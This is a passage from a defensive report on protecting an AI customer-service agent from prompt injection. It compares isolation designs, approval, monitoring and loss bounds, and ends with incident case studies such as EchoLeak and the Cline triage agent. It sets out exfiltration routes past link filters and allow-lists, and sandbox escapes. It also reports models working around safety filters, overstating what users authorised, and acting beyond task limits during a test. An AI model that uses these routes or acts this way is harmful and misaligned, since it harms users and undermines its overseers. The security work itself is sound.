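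Labels alone would make an agent almost useless, because it could no longer take consequential actions after reading one untrusted email. FIDES therefore hides a tool result in a variable whenever reading it would make the agent's context less trusted or more confidential. The agent can then ask a quarantined model about the result and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so a policy may let the agent act on it even though it came from untrusted text.

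*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole design on such restricted answers. Its quarantined agent can pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. Free text can go into a variable, but the privileged agent never reads it.

Their shopping agent, for example, converts each product review into two numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent receives the median of each, so one malicious review among many has little effect. Their bug-fixing agent passes on only the number of the faulty file and the line numbers. The shop could do the same with photographs by having a quarantined model report whether the item looks broken and which of the customer's products it appears to be.

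### Fewer attacks, fewer finished tasks

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared CaMeL with several other defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small. They also tested their own design, CapLite, in which the model commits to its actions before reading any results. Software then blocks any action whose recipient, amount or object doesn't appear in the user's request, unless the user confirms it. The table shows their results alongside those for FIDES and restricted data types.

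| Design and test | Successful attacks, without and with the design | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the design |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (Xu and colleagues) | 2,322 → 20, of 13,935 | 59.4% → 24.9% |
| CapLite (Xu and colleagues) | 2,322 → 0, of 13,935 | 59.4% → 28.1% |
| FIDES, office work (Costa and colleagues) | 33 → 0 | 75.0% → 59.0% |
| FIDES, travel | 11 → 0 | 70.0% → 41.0% |
| FIDES, banking | 48 → 0 | 98.8% → 52.5% |
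| FIDES, Slack | 60 → 0 | 93.3% → 47.6% |
| Data types, shopping (Jacob and colleagues) | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Data types, calendar | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Data types, bug fixing | 94.3% → 0% | 49.7% → 14.6% |

The counts of zero successful attacks are stronger evidence than a filter's catch rate, because they depend on what the software permits rather than on how well a model recognised the attacks. But they cover only attacks that break the rules in force. Without its policy checks, FIDES let through 21 attacks.

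How many more tasks go unfinished after a redesign depends on how much of the untrusted text the agent needs to understand. A calendar agent can do its job with a list of time slots. A programmer's description of a bug contains much more than a file and line number, and without that description the bug-fixing agent's successes fell by more than two thirds. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is supposed to prevent. The shop's work is more like the calendar agent's, since a category, an order number and a verdict on a photograph are enough for most complaints.

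How much performance a redesign loses also depends on the model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CaMeL often failed because a small model couldn't write a working program. The worst model produced no usable program in 68% of cases. Among Google's small Gemma 4 models, that share fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a model trained to reason at length. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that separate channels between agents reduced the strongest models' performance only a little. The 24.9% in the table is therefore probably too pessimistic for a leading model in late 2026.

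A better model doesn't help if it also has to write the security rules. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, which has the agent's own model draft a policy listing the permitted actions. Across the Qwen3 family, the rate of successful attacks on Progent rose from 3.0% to 14.2% as the models got larger, because larger models followed injected instructions more readily and the policies they wrote didn't offset this. The shop's developers should write the rules themselves.

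CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task in these tests, compared with 28,000 for the unprotected agent and 17,100 for CapLite. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for input alone, CaMeL would cost about $0.75 a task, compared with $0.22 for the unprotected agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL also takes 10 to 100 times as long as an unprotected agent, which averaged 11 seconds a task on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Customers would notice a few extra minutes in a live chat, but not while waiting for an email.

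A good filter can seem better than a redesign because it lets the system complete more tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, and 2.5% with CaMeL. The system completed 90% of tasks with PromptArmor but only 27.5% with CaMeL. The shop may reasonably prefer PromptArmor if a successful attack would do little harm, but not if one could expose the customer database.

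### Separation of duties

Jing assumes that the attacker already controls the agent, a worse starting position than in the other studies, and measures how many harmful actions the surrounding software stops. The design borrows from accounting, where the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the log.

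The test had 313 cases for an agent with command-line access to a Windows computer. There were 54 normal operations, 74 openly dangerous ones and 122 dangerous ones in disguise, for example with a protected folder's location written in an unusual way. The others involved tampering with approvals or breaking parts of the system. Jing ran the cases against eight versions with different combinations of controls. The main results come from the 117 disguised attacks that could actually run:

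| Version | Disguised attacks permitted, of 117 |
|---|---|
| No controls | 115 (98.3%) |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) |
| Full design, without a sandbox | 36 (30.8%) |
| Full design, plus a check that files haven't changed since approval | 36 (30.8%) |
| The same, plus the operating system's sandbox | 9 (7.7%) |

The last two rows differ only in the sandbox, so comparing them (an ablation) isolates its effect. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the rest of the design let through. Many of these named a forbidden location in a form that the gate didn't recognise. The operating system has to identify the file a command refers to before accessing it, so a disguised name makes less difference at that level.

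The file check made no difference to disguised commands because it deals with another attack, in which the agent gets approval for a file and then changes it. With the check, the system blocked 90.3% of attacks on approvals, up from 61.3% without it. A developer who looked only at the table might have removed a useful control.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. Although the rates are close, none of the five attacks predicted to succeed in the simulation did so in the real sandbox. Three of the real successes only deleted files in the agent's own workspace. One was a clear escape, in which the agent deleted a file on another drive, where the sandbox didn't restrict deletion. The overall rate is therefore more believable than the simulated result for any particular attack.

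The full system also blocked 6 of the 54 normal operations (11.1%). The gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox did not, so giving both the same list of allowed folders should prevent many of these blocks.

Testing uncovered four programming defects that design reviews had missed. One let the agent swap a file after approval, and another let it use the same approval twice. To guard against both, each of the shop's refund approvals should cover one order and one amount, and expire once the shop has paid.

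### Human approval

Jing's rates count every referral to a person as an approval, so an attentive reviewer would improve on them.

Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He also cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues share the concern and cite research on mental fatigue, annoying privacy notices in apps, and lay people's tendency to rely too much on algorithms. None of that research measured how often people approve an agent's harmful actions. These sources give good reasons to expect careless approvals, but no error rate that the shop could use in a calculation.

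Even careful reviewers can approve a harmful action without recognizing it. In their case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an outgoing email can hide confidential data in invisible characters. The person approving a computer command may not understand it. An attacker who controls a coding agent can have it add a reference to a malicious package, then wait for the programmer to install the package when the program fails to run.

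Approval works best when requests are rare and the reviewer sees the exact action alongside evidence that the agent didn't write. For a refund, the clerk should see the amount, the photograph, the order and any earlier refunds directly from the shop's records, not just the assistant's summary. If 300 of the day's messages lead to refund requests and each takes a minute, reviewing them takes five hours, compared with 83 hours to approve all 10,000 drafts. An unanswered request should count as a refusal, as it does in Jing's system when a person is meant to decide.

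A second agent can't adequately replace the clerk, because the same injection may influence it if it reads the same email. Jing also cites an industry warning that agents can get around the separation of duties by approving one another's requests.

### What still gets through

None of these designs can detect when a customer is lying. A photograph of somebody else's broken teapot would still lead to a valid refund request. Jacob and colleagues concede the same weakness. In their example, an agent trades shares based on social media, and someone could mislead it by posting false bad news about a company.

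Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find this problem in several of their ten case studies. A malicious product review can still claim every advantage on the list, and a CV can still make the quarantined model overstate the candidate's years of experience. They argue that an attacker could do much the same by writing a glowing review or a particularly good CV. The redesign is still a real improvement, because it limits the attacker to misrepresenting their own product or experience and prevents them from affecting other products or candidates.

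Attackers can also mislead people by making a chatbot leave things out. One case study describes a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by showing only exact passages from the official leaflet. A user can still manipulate it into omitting a warning about who shouldn't take the drug. In another case study, a chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor, and the patient's message can distort the summary.

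Attackers can use permitted actions to steal data. An email assistant with a fixed plan to search the user's mail and reply to a message can't send a second email, but instructions hidden in the incoming message might widen the search and put the results in the reply. With a dual-model design, the reply might carry a new injection to a colleague's assistant. A file assistant limited to finding and moving files might still move confidential ones to a public drive. The shop's limits on orders and recipients leave an attacker little to steal this way.

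An attacker may also be able to choose among the steps of a legitimate plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for agents that use ordinary tools, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. One prepared step was to close any cookie notice, so an advertisement disguised as one could get the agent to click through to a malicious website without departing from its plan.

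Policies on arguments don't help much here, because a click has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues instead compared the screen with the page's underlying code and asked a second model to confirm each target. They also built attacks against both checks and expect any such defence to remain probabilistic. The shop can avoid this problem by giving its assistant specific tools for orders, replies and refunds instead of a browser logged in to the shop's systems.

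## When can a remaining risk be accepted and monitored?

Even after a redesign, the shop's assistant will sometimes refund a customer who lied about a broken teapot, and some of its replies will be clumsy. The shop can accept a remaining risk and monitor it if six conditions hold:

1. A limit caps the loss. Ordinary software enforces the limit, and the shop can afford to lose the whole amount.
2. Staff can undo the harm or fully make up for it.
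3. The event leaves a trace that the assistant can't alter.
4. Someone can respond before the harm becomes serious, even if an attack starts on a Saturday night.
5. Someone with authority owns the risk. This person can approve the possible loss and can switch the function off.
6. A stated event triggers a review, such as a new tool, a new model or a loss above $1,000.

Ownership of a system's risks is easy to neglect because the system runs without it. David C wants risk owners, as well as security teams, to know that no product can fully remove prompt injection. An owner who believes that a filter has solved the problem hasn't accepted the risk. ASD's ACSC recommends written policies that define who owns an agent's risks and who is legally accountable for it. The shop's owner or finance manager should own the refund tool's risks. The developer who built the tool understands it best, but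 can't accept a possible loss of thousands of dollars on the shop's behalf.

The review matters because the owner accepted the risk of the system as it was at the time. If a developer later adds a tool that sends $20 vouchers, the shop could lose money in a new way, and nobody has approved that risk.

### Leaked records and clumsy replies

A leak of customer records usually fails the second condition, because nobody can take back a list of home addresses once an attacker has it. It also fails the fourth, because the serious harm would already have happened even if an alert reached staff one second after the email left.

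Passwords and access keys are a partial exception because staff can cancel them, unlike a customer's home address. But an attacker may already have used a key to copy data, and cancelling the key doesn't undo that. ASD's ACSC recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, so that a stolen one is useful only briefly.

Whether a risk can be accepted also depends on who would bear the loss. The shop's owner can decide to risk the shop's money, but a leak of addresses mostly harms customers, who never agreed to the risk.

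Occasional poor wording is usually an acceptable risk. If the assistant sends a brusque reply to someone whose teapot arrived in pieces, the shop may lose a customer. But the message is on record, staff can apologise, and a day's delay in noticing it makes little difference. The head of customer service could own this risk and review it if, say, more than five customers complain about replies in a week.

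This applies only to mistakes in tone. If the assistant tells a customer that a cracked glass teapot is still safe for boiling water, someone may get burned, and an apology won't undo that. The shop should therefore assess dangerous advice as a separate risk, even though the assistant makes both kinds of mistake through the same reply tool.

### The most the shop can lose before someone stops it

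In the dual-model version of the assistant, a clerk approves every refund. Suppose the shop gets 300 refund requests a day and wants to spare its clerks the routine ones. It lets the harness automatically pay up to 20 refunds an hour, each for at most $200, and sends the rest to clerks. Requests average 12.5 an hour, so the clerks would mostly see the overflow from busy periods.

Staff check the refund log every three hours and need up to an hour to recognise a fraud and switch off automatic refunds. An attack can then run for four hours, and the most the shop can lose is

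$200 per refund × 20 refunds an hour × 4 hours = $16,000.

If an automatic alert and an on-call employee can stop the attack within one hour, the maximum falls to $4,000. If the only monitoring is someone reading the log every evening, an attack can run for a full day and cost $96,000.

Monitoring affects only the number of hours in this calculation. The $200 limit and the hourly cap are design controls that the harness enforces. Without the cap, monitoring would not limit the loss. In the first version of the assistant, attackers could have used the whole daily allowance of 12,000 messages before anyone checked the log. The estimated loss was $12 million, and a four-hour response would not have reduced it.

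The shop also has to define the hour carefully. If the count resets at the start of each clock hour, an attacker can take 20 refunds just before two o'clock and 20 more just after. A four-hour attack can span five clock hours, which raises the maximum to $20,000. The harness avoids this by counting the refunds paid in the previous 60 minutes.

The response time used must be the slowest one. If nobody is on duty between eight in the evening and eight in the morning, an attacker has 12 hours and the loss can reach $48,000, however quickly the day shift reacts. The shop could pay someone to be on call, or it could lower the cap at night to four refunds an hour, which limits the overnight loss to $9,600.

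A patient fraudster may never trigger an alert. One wrongful $45 refund a day adds up to $16,425 in a year, about as much as the four-hour attack. To find this kind of fraud, staff need to check a random sample of refunds each week, including ones that look normal.

Whether to accept the $16,000 loss depends partly on what it would cost to avoid. Reviewing all 300 requests would take the clerks five hours a day. At $20 an hour, that comes to $36,500 a year, so full review would be cheaper only if the shop suffered at least three four-hour attacks a year, each causing the maximum loss. This comparison makes automation look slightly better than it is, because clerks would also catch some ordinary false claims about broken teapots. Even so, a shop that can absorb a $16,000 loss could reasonably automate these refunds.

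### What to log

David C advises developers to work out what an attacker might want from the system and what normal use looks like, and then log enough to tell the two apart. This may mean keeping the model's full input and output, along with every tool call. For each message, the shop's harness should record:

- the verified customer, the assembled prompt, and the versions of the model and instructions;
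- every tool call the model requested, with its arguments, including calls the harness refused;
- the rule that allowed or refused each call;
- the tool's result and the reply that went out;
- the name of anyone who approved an action, and the evidence they saw.

The harness, not the model, should write this log. A model under an attacker's influence might label a fraudulent refund as routine, so its output is weak evidence. ASD's ACSC recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the system's logs. It also advises logging every change to an agent's identity or permissions, so the shop could see whether someone had raised the refund limit.

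Investigators can't always reconstruct an event by running the same prompt again. The agencies point out that an agent may act differently even when prompts appear identical, partly because models generate text with some randomness. The log therefore has to record what the model produced at the time.

A complete log is far too long for staff to read. On a normal day, the assistant makes 30,000 model calls, each with about 2,000 tokens in and 200 out. That is 66 million tokens, or roughly 50 million words, which would take one person about 3,300 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Much of the log repeats the same instructions and refund policy, which appear in every prompt. The shop can store those once and record only the version number, but staff will still need software to select what they should read.

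The log is also a new target for attackers, because it holds customers' names, addresses and complaints, and perhaps a card number that someone pasted into an email. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring agents without compromising users' privacy as an open research problem. As a simple compromise, the shop could delete the full text after 30 days, let only a few employees open it before then, and keep the much smaller record of tool calls for longer.

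### Failed tool calls as a warning

David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and that failed tool calls could reveal these attempts early.

Suppose a fraudster's first email gets the assistant to request an order, and the harness blocks the request because the order belongs to another customer. The second email gets the assistant to request a $200 refund on a $45 order, and the harness blocks that too. The third gets it to request a $45 refund, which breaks no rule. An employee who had seen the two blocked requests could have stopped the third.

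Refused calls are probably a better sign of an attack than suspicious wording. Honest messages vastly outnumber attacks, so most alerts from a filter on incoming emails are false. An honest complaint seldom leads the assistant to request somebody else's order, though it can happen when the model misreads a digit. The shop might therefore wait for two refusals from the same sender in a day before passing that sender's emails to a clerk. An honest customer caught by this rule would still get an answer.

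The harness should also count refusals across all senders, because attackers can use many addresses. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, attacking agents made up to 320 queries per scenario. With a daily limit of 20 messages per sender, an attacker would need 16 addresses to send that many in a day. Sixteen new correspondents whose emails all lead to refused calls would stand out, even if each caused only one refusal.

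This warning won't always come. An attacker can buy access to the same model, test attacks on a copy of the shop's system and send only one that works. A customer who sends a photograph of somebody else's teapot doesn't trigger a refusal either, because the refund request is valid.

### From an alert to a restart

An alert is useful only if it leads a person or software to act. ASD's ACSC recommends monitoring rules that can pause an agent, and procedures that automatically restrict its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, if the harness blocks more than ten calls in an hour, it could switch off automatic refunds and send every request to a clerk, while the assistant continues to answer questions about deliveries. A false alarm would only take up some of the clerks' time, so the shop can set the threshold low.

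Next, staff save a copy of the log and list every refund since the first suspicious call. They try to reverse the wrongful payments and contact any customers affected. If the trouble began after a change to the prompt, the model or a tool, the developers roll back to the last version that worked. If the assistant had a memory, they would also restore its notes from before the attack, because a poisoned note would still be there after a restart. Rolling back software can't retrieve an email that has already been sent, so being able to do it is no reason to accept the risk of a leak.

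The developers then have to find out how the attack worked before they turn automatic refunds back on. The $16,000 bound covers only one attack, so if the same route is still open after the restart, the attacker can use it again and the shop can lose another $16,000.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes how the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, responded after some agents acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task, during a test of hacking ability. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind. It tightened limits on the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and by 1 October it could resume most of them. The first and third changes reduced what could go wrong, so the institute was not relying on monitoring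 alone.

ASD's ACSC advises organisations to test their response procedures in advance. The shop can use such a drill to check its estimate of the maximum loss. A developer triggers a harmless alert on a Sunday without warning and measures how long automatic refunds take to stop. If they take 90 minutes, an attacker can get 20 refunds at the start and 20 more after the first hour. The maximum loss is then $8,000, and the owner, who accepted $4,000, needs to decide again whether to accept the risk.

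### Fraud that looks like routine work

Monitoring can find very rare events. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1, a vetted-user version of its September 2026 model, working around safety filters or broken permission checks. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised. In these and related cases, which made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model was trying to finish the user's task. At the same rate, the shop's 30,000 daily calls would produce up to three such events a day, although its assistant has far fewer opportunities to misbehave. Anthropic's figure includes only the cases its monitoring caught.

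Fraud is harder to find when every step looks legitimate. In the purchasing example from ASD's ACSC, the organisation had reviewed the agent's permissions only once, at launch, and other agents had come to accept whatever it produced. When an attacker used those permissions to approve payments, no alert went off. The log attributed each payment to a trusted agent, which delayed detection.

The log in this example accurately recorded that the agent's account approved the payments, but it didn't show who had influenced the agent. More entries of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The organisation needed to record which tool or document each decision relied on, and to compare the payments with evidence from outside the agent, such as deliveries and signed contracts. The shop could likewise compare its refunds with returned parcels and the courier's damage reports.

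The shop's four-hour figure assumes that an employee who reads the refund log can recognise the fraud. If the refunds look normal, the attack can continue until the shop next compares them with outside evidence. If it does this weekly, the calculation becomes $200 × 20 × 168 hours, or $672,000. The customers' real orders would keep the loss well below that, but the owner can't rely on $16,000 as the maximum for every kind of fraud. The shop could make the comparison daily or add a daily cap on the total value of refunds.

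Larger systems add further monitoring problems. When several agents share a decision, such as approving a payment, the agencies warn that fragmented logs can make it difficult to work out which agent caused an error. Agents can also act faster than people can follow. Frontier Model Forum concedes that monitoring strategies designed around human actions may not be enough for agents that run long tasks with many sub-agents. These difficulties may grow. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

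### How much risk may remain?

Government agencies and AI companies agree that some risk of prompt injection will remain, but they disagree about how much of it an organisation should accept.

ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their reasons go beyond prompt injection. Every tool and data source gives attackers another way in, and a failure in one component can spread to others. The security tools and standards for agents are immature. Tests of agents can miss serious problems, and some models behave differently when they are being evaluated. An organisation may therefore believe its remaining risk is small without being able to confirm it. Until the tools, standards and tests improve, the agencies would put "resilience, reversibility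 and risk containment over efficiency gains".

A strict reading of this advice would rule out many agents already in use. But the same guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took part in them. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent agency of ASD's ACSC, presented the advice as a starting point. It encourages organisations to adopt AI, beginning with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy as confidence in the safeguards grows.

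AI companies already sell agents that browse the web and write software, often with access to a user's accounts or files. They defend these products with several layers of protection. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that agents shouldn't rely on detection alone, but argues that deterministic controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness, so it recommends combining them with filters. Its examples of other protections include one-time permission to use sensitive information and a mode in which the agent works without the user's login details. It also argues that users who are better equipped to judge the risks may reasonably accept more of them.

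OpenAI takes a similar view. Its March 2026 guidance, as summarised by the security company Penligent, is to design a system so that a successful manipulation has limited impact. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The companies can also cite falling attack success rates. The Claude figures below come from Anthropic's own tests and a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported by The Decoder and Digital Applied (2026). The other two come from the studies by Wallace and colleagues and by Kurakin and colleagues.

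| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding agent, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
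| GPT-5.6 | Attacks by OpenAI's GPT-Red, one set of scenarios | Under 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 cooperating agents, up to 320 queries | 34% of scenarios |

These tests used different attackers and counted success differently, so readers can't use the table to rank the companies. If the 0.41% for coding agents is the success rate of a single attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the defence is far stronger.

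The improvement between models is easier to interpret because the test stays the same. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 made its largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. The Claude results in the table date from June and July 2026. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the injection assessment of the company's next model.

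Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved despite low attack success rates. It tested its browser extension against a program that tries and combines many known attack techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that 1% of attacks succeeded in those tests and describes this as a meaningful risk.

The benefit of a low attack success rate depends on how much harm one success can do. Suppose ten attackers a day each make 15 attempts on the shop's assistant, and the Gray Swan rates apply. With Opus 4.8, the shop would expect 10 × 0.055 = 0.55 successful attackers a day, or about one every two days. With Opus 5, it would expect one every five days. If each success costs the shop at most one $200 refund, the expected loss falls from $110 to $40 a day, which is a good reason to change models. If one success exposes every customer's address, changing models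 delays that exposure by about three days on average.

The companies' figures therefore cover only some of the risks the agencies raise. An injection rate doesn't measure whether an agent has too many permissions, misreads an honest request or leaves a log that nobody can interpret. But the agencies rely on hypothetical scenarios and give no failure rates, so an organisation can't use their guidance to work out how much safety it would gain by rejecting a particular use.

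For the shop, the agencies' caution fits anything that could expose many customers' records, because that loss can't be reversed, however rarely an injection succeeds. The companies' approach is reasonable for refunds under a cap. Order lookups are less clear because home addresses are sensitive data, and a strict reader of the guidance would keep them away from the assistant altogether. But if the assistant can open only the verified customer's orders and write only to that customer, an attacker who controls it learns very little. The agencies ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the restricted lookup is low-risk by that test.

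### When to leave a function out

When a risk can't be designed out and doesn't meet the conditions for acceptance, the shop shouldn't deploy the function that creates it. The UK Government's guidance calls this option "terminate", and the shop can apply it to a single function while keeping the rest of the assistant.

Suppose the shop sometimes gets emails from people who say they are police officers and urgently need a customer's address. Some of these requests are genuine. The manager wants the assistant to handle them because they tend to arrive at night.

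Validation can't settle whether a request for a customer's address really comes from the police. The sender's address may be fake, and a well-written request looks the same from an officer as from a violent former partner. The shop can't remove the danger by restricting the assistant to the sender's own orders, because answering these requests means disclosing somebody else's. It can't accept the risk either, because nobody can take back the customer's address once it is disclosed. An employee could phone the police station to check, but that is the important part of the work, so the assistant would add almost nothing. The shop should leave these requests to staff.

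Developers have to leave a function out by withholding the tool or permission it needs. Telling the model not to disclose addresses isn't enough, because an attacker may still get it to disclose them. In the redesigned assistant, the lookup tool opens only the verified customer's orders, so the assistant can't access other customers' addresses.

If the shop decides not to give the assistant this function, a genuine officer may have to wait until morning, unless someone is on call. A tired clerk might also believe a convincing caller, so the assistant should be compared with the people or software that would otherwise do the job. In this case the clerk, unlike the assistant, can look up the station's number independently and speak to someone there.

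Sometimes the alternative doesn't need a language model. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including eliminating low-value tasks. If most of the shop's emails ask where a parcel is, a tracking page behind the customer's login would answer them without reading any untrusted text. The assistant would process fewer messages, leaving the shop with fewer risks to accept.

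## What do real incidents show about relying on the wrong kind of control?

Companies running assistants and agents have faced the same choices as the shop, and some relied on a control that couldn't address the risk. The table separates researchers' demonstrations, which harmed nobody, from attacks with known victims and from accidents that involved no attacker.

| Made public | System | Type | Known harm |
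|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Demonstration | None |
| July 2025 | Replit's coding agent | Accident | Live database deleted, later recovered |
| February 2026 | Cline's issue-sorting agent | Attack | Unrequested software on users' computers |
| April 2026 | Cursor's coding agent at PocketOS | Accident | 30-hour outage |
| June 2026 | Meta's Instagram recovery tool | Attack | 20,225 people affected |
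| June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | Demonstration | None |

A repair closes one instance of a problem if it only blocks the route a particular attack took, and it closes the class if it removes something every attack of that kind needs. For example, adding a phrase to a deny-list closes one instance, while parameterised queries close the class of SQL injection wherever developers use them.

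### EchoLeak: three controls in a row

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions about work by searching whatever that employee can open, including their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email its employees, and Copilot may retrieve those emails when it answers a question.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could get Copilot to send confidential data out of a company. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, without clicking anything.

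Microsoft relied on three controls to protect Copilot. A classifier was meant to keep injected instructions from reaching the model, and a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. A content security policy restricted the browser to loading images from approved addresses, so that an image request couldn't carry data elsewhere.

Each control failed for a different reason. The classifier let the email through because it read like ordinary instructions to an employee. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real injections to train such classifiers on. The link filter caught the usual link syntax but missed another that the display software also accepts. The browser rule worked as written, but its approved list included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request.

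Only the classifier was probabilistic. The link filter and the browser rule were ordinary software, so once the researchers had found gaps in them, they could exploit those gaps reliably.

Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025 and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to extract data from a production system, but only researchers are known to have used the flaw this way.

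Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public information and didn't reproduce the attack, describe two changes to Copilot. Its improved filter now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly changed the design by adding options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts.

The design change comes closer to preventing this whole class of attack. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. But Copilot would then miss some relevant messages, such as a supplier's warning about a delay. In their table of countermeasures, they also predict that using only internal sources by default would not stop the leak, possibly because an employee could still ask Copilot to include outside mail. These predictions are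 theoretical, so there is little evidence for either one.

### The same product a year later

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment that takes its title from Ravia's report, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Another variant appeared in June 2026, again in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a demonstration against Copilot's enterprise search in which an employee had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions and looked through the employee's mail. An output filter was supposed to make the answer harmless, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already sent the data. The browser rule failed as it had in EchoLeak, because the approved list included a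 Microsoft service that fetches outside addresses, this time Bing's rather than Teams'.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical, records no exploitation and lists it as fully mitigated. It doesn't describe what Microsoft changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix also covers similar flaws.

If Microsoft had taken every request-forwarding service off its approved list after EchoLeak, SearchLeak's last step would have failed. Varonis now advises security teams to look for such services in their own lists. Poireault reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel has seen a similar problem with lists of approved commands, some of which made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. Anyone who adds an entry to an approved list therefore has to consider everything the entry can do, including what it can pass on.

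The official records classify both flaws as a familiar kind of software bug. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise "special elements", a family of bugs that includes SQL injection, and Microsoft's SearchLeak record uses a closely related category. This category fits the links and images, because software can recognise their syntax and make it harmless. But the instructions in EchoLeak's email were ordinary sentences, with no special elements to neutralise.

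The shop's harness already strips links and images from replies. It could avoid EchoLeak's link-filter problem by sending replies as plain text, which has no link syntax for a filter to miss. The harness would still have to remove bare web addresses, because some email programs turn them into links.

### A coding agent that any stranger could instruct

Cline makes an AI coding tool with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, the company added an agent running Claude to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people file on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked.

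Cline relied on limited permissions. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent's workflow could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. That restriction held, but the workflow shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly job that published test versions of Cline's software. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache for the nightly job to run, and that job's credentials could also publish the versions ordinary users install.

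Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he lists three later attempts to reach the company, none of which got a substantive reply. He published the flaw on 9 February, 39 days after his first report, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Cline also began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program. The management page they checked didn't list the exposed token, so it showed no active ones. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an altered version of the program, which remained the current version for about eight hours.

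This attack did mild harm to its victims. Anyone who installed the altered version also got OpenClaw, an agent they hadn't asked for. Cline says OpenClaw is legitimate software and poses no security risk, but OpenClaw's long list of security advisories casts doubt on the second claim. The attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

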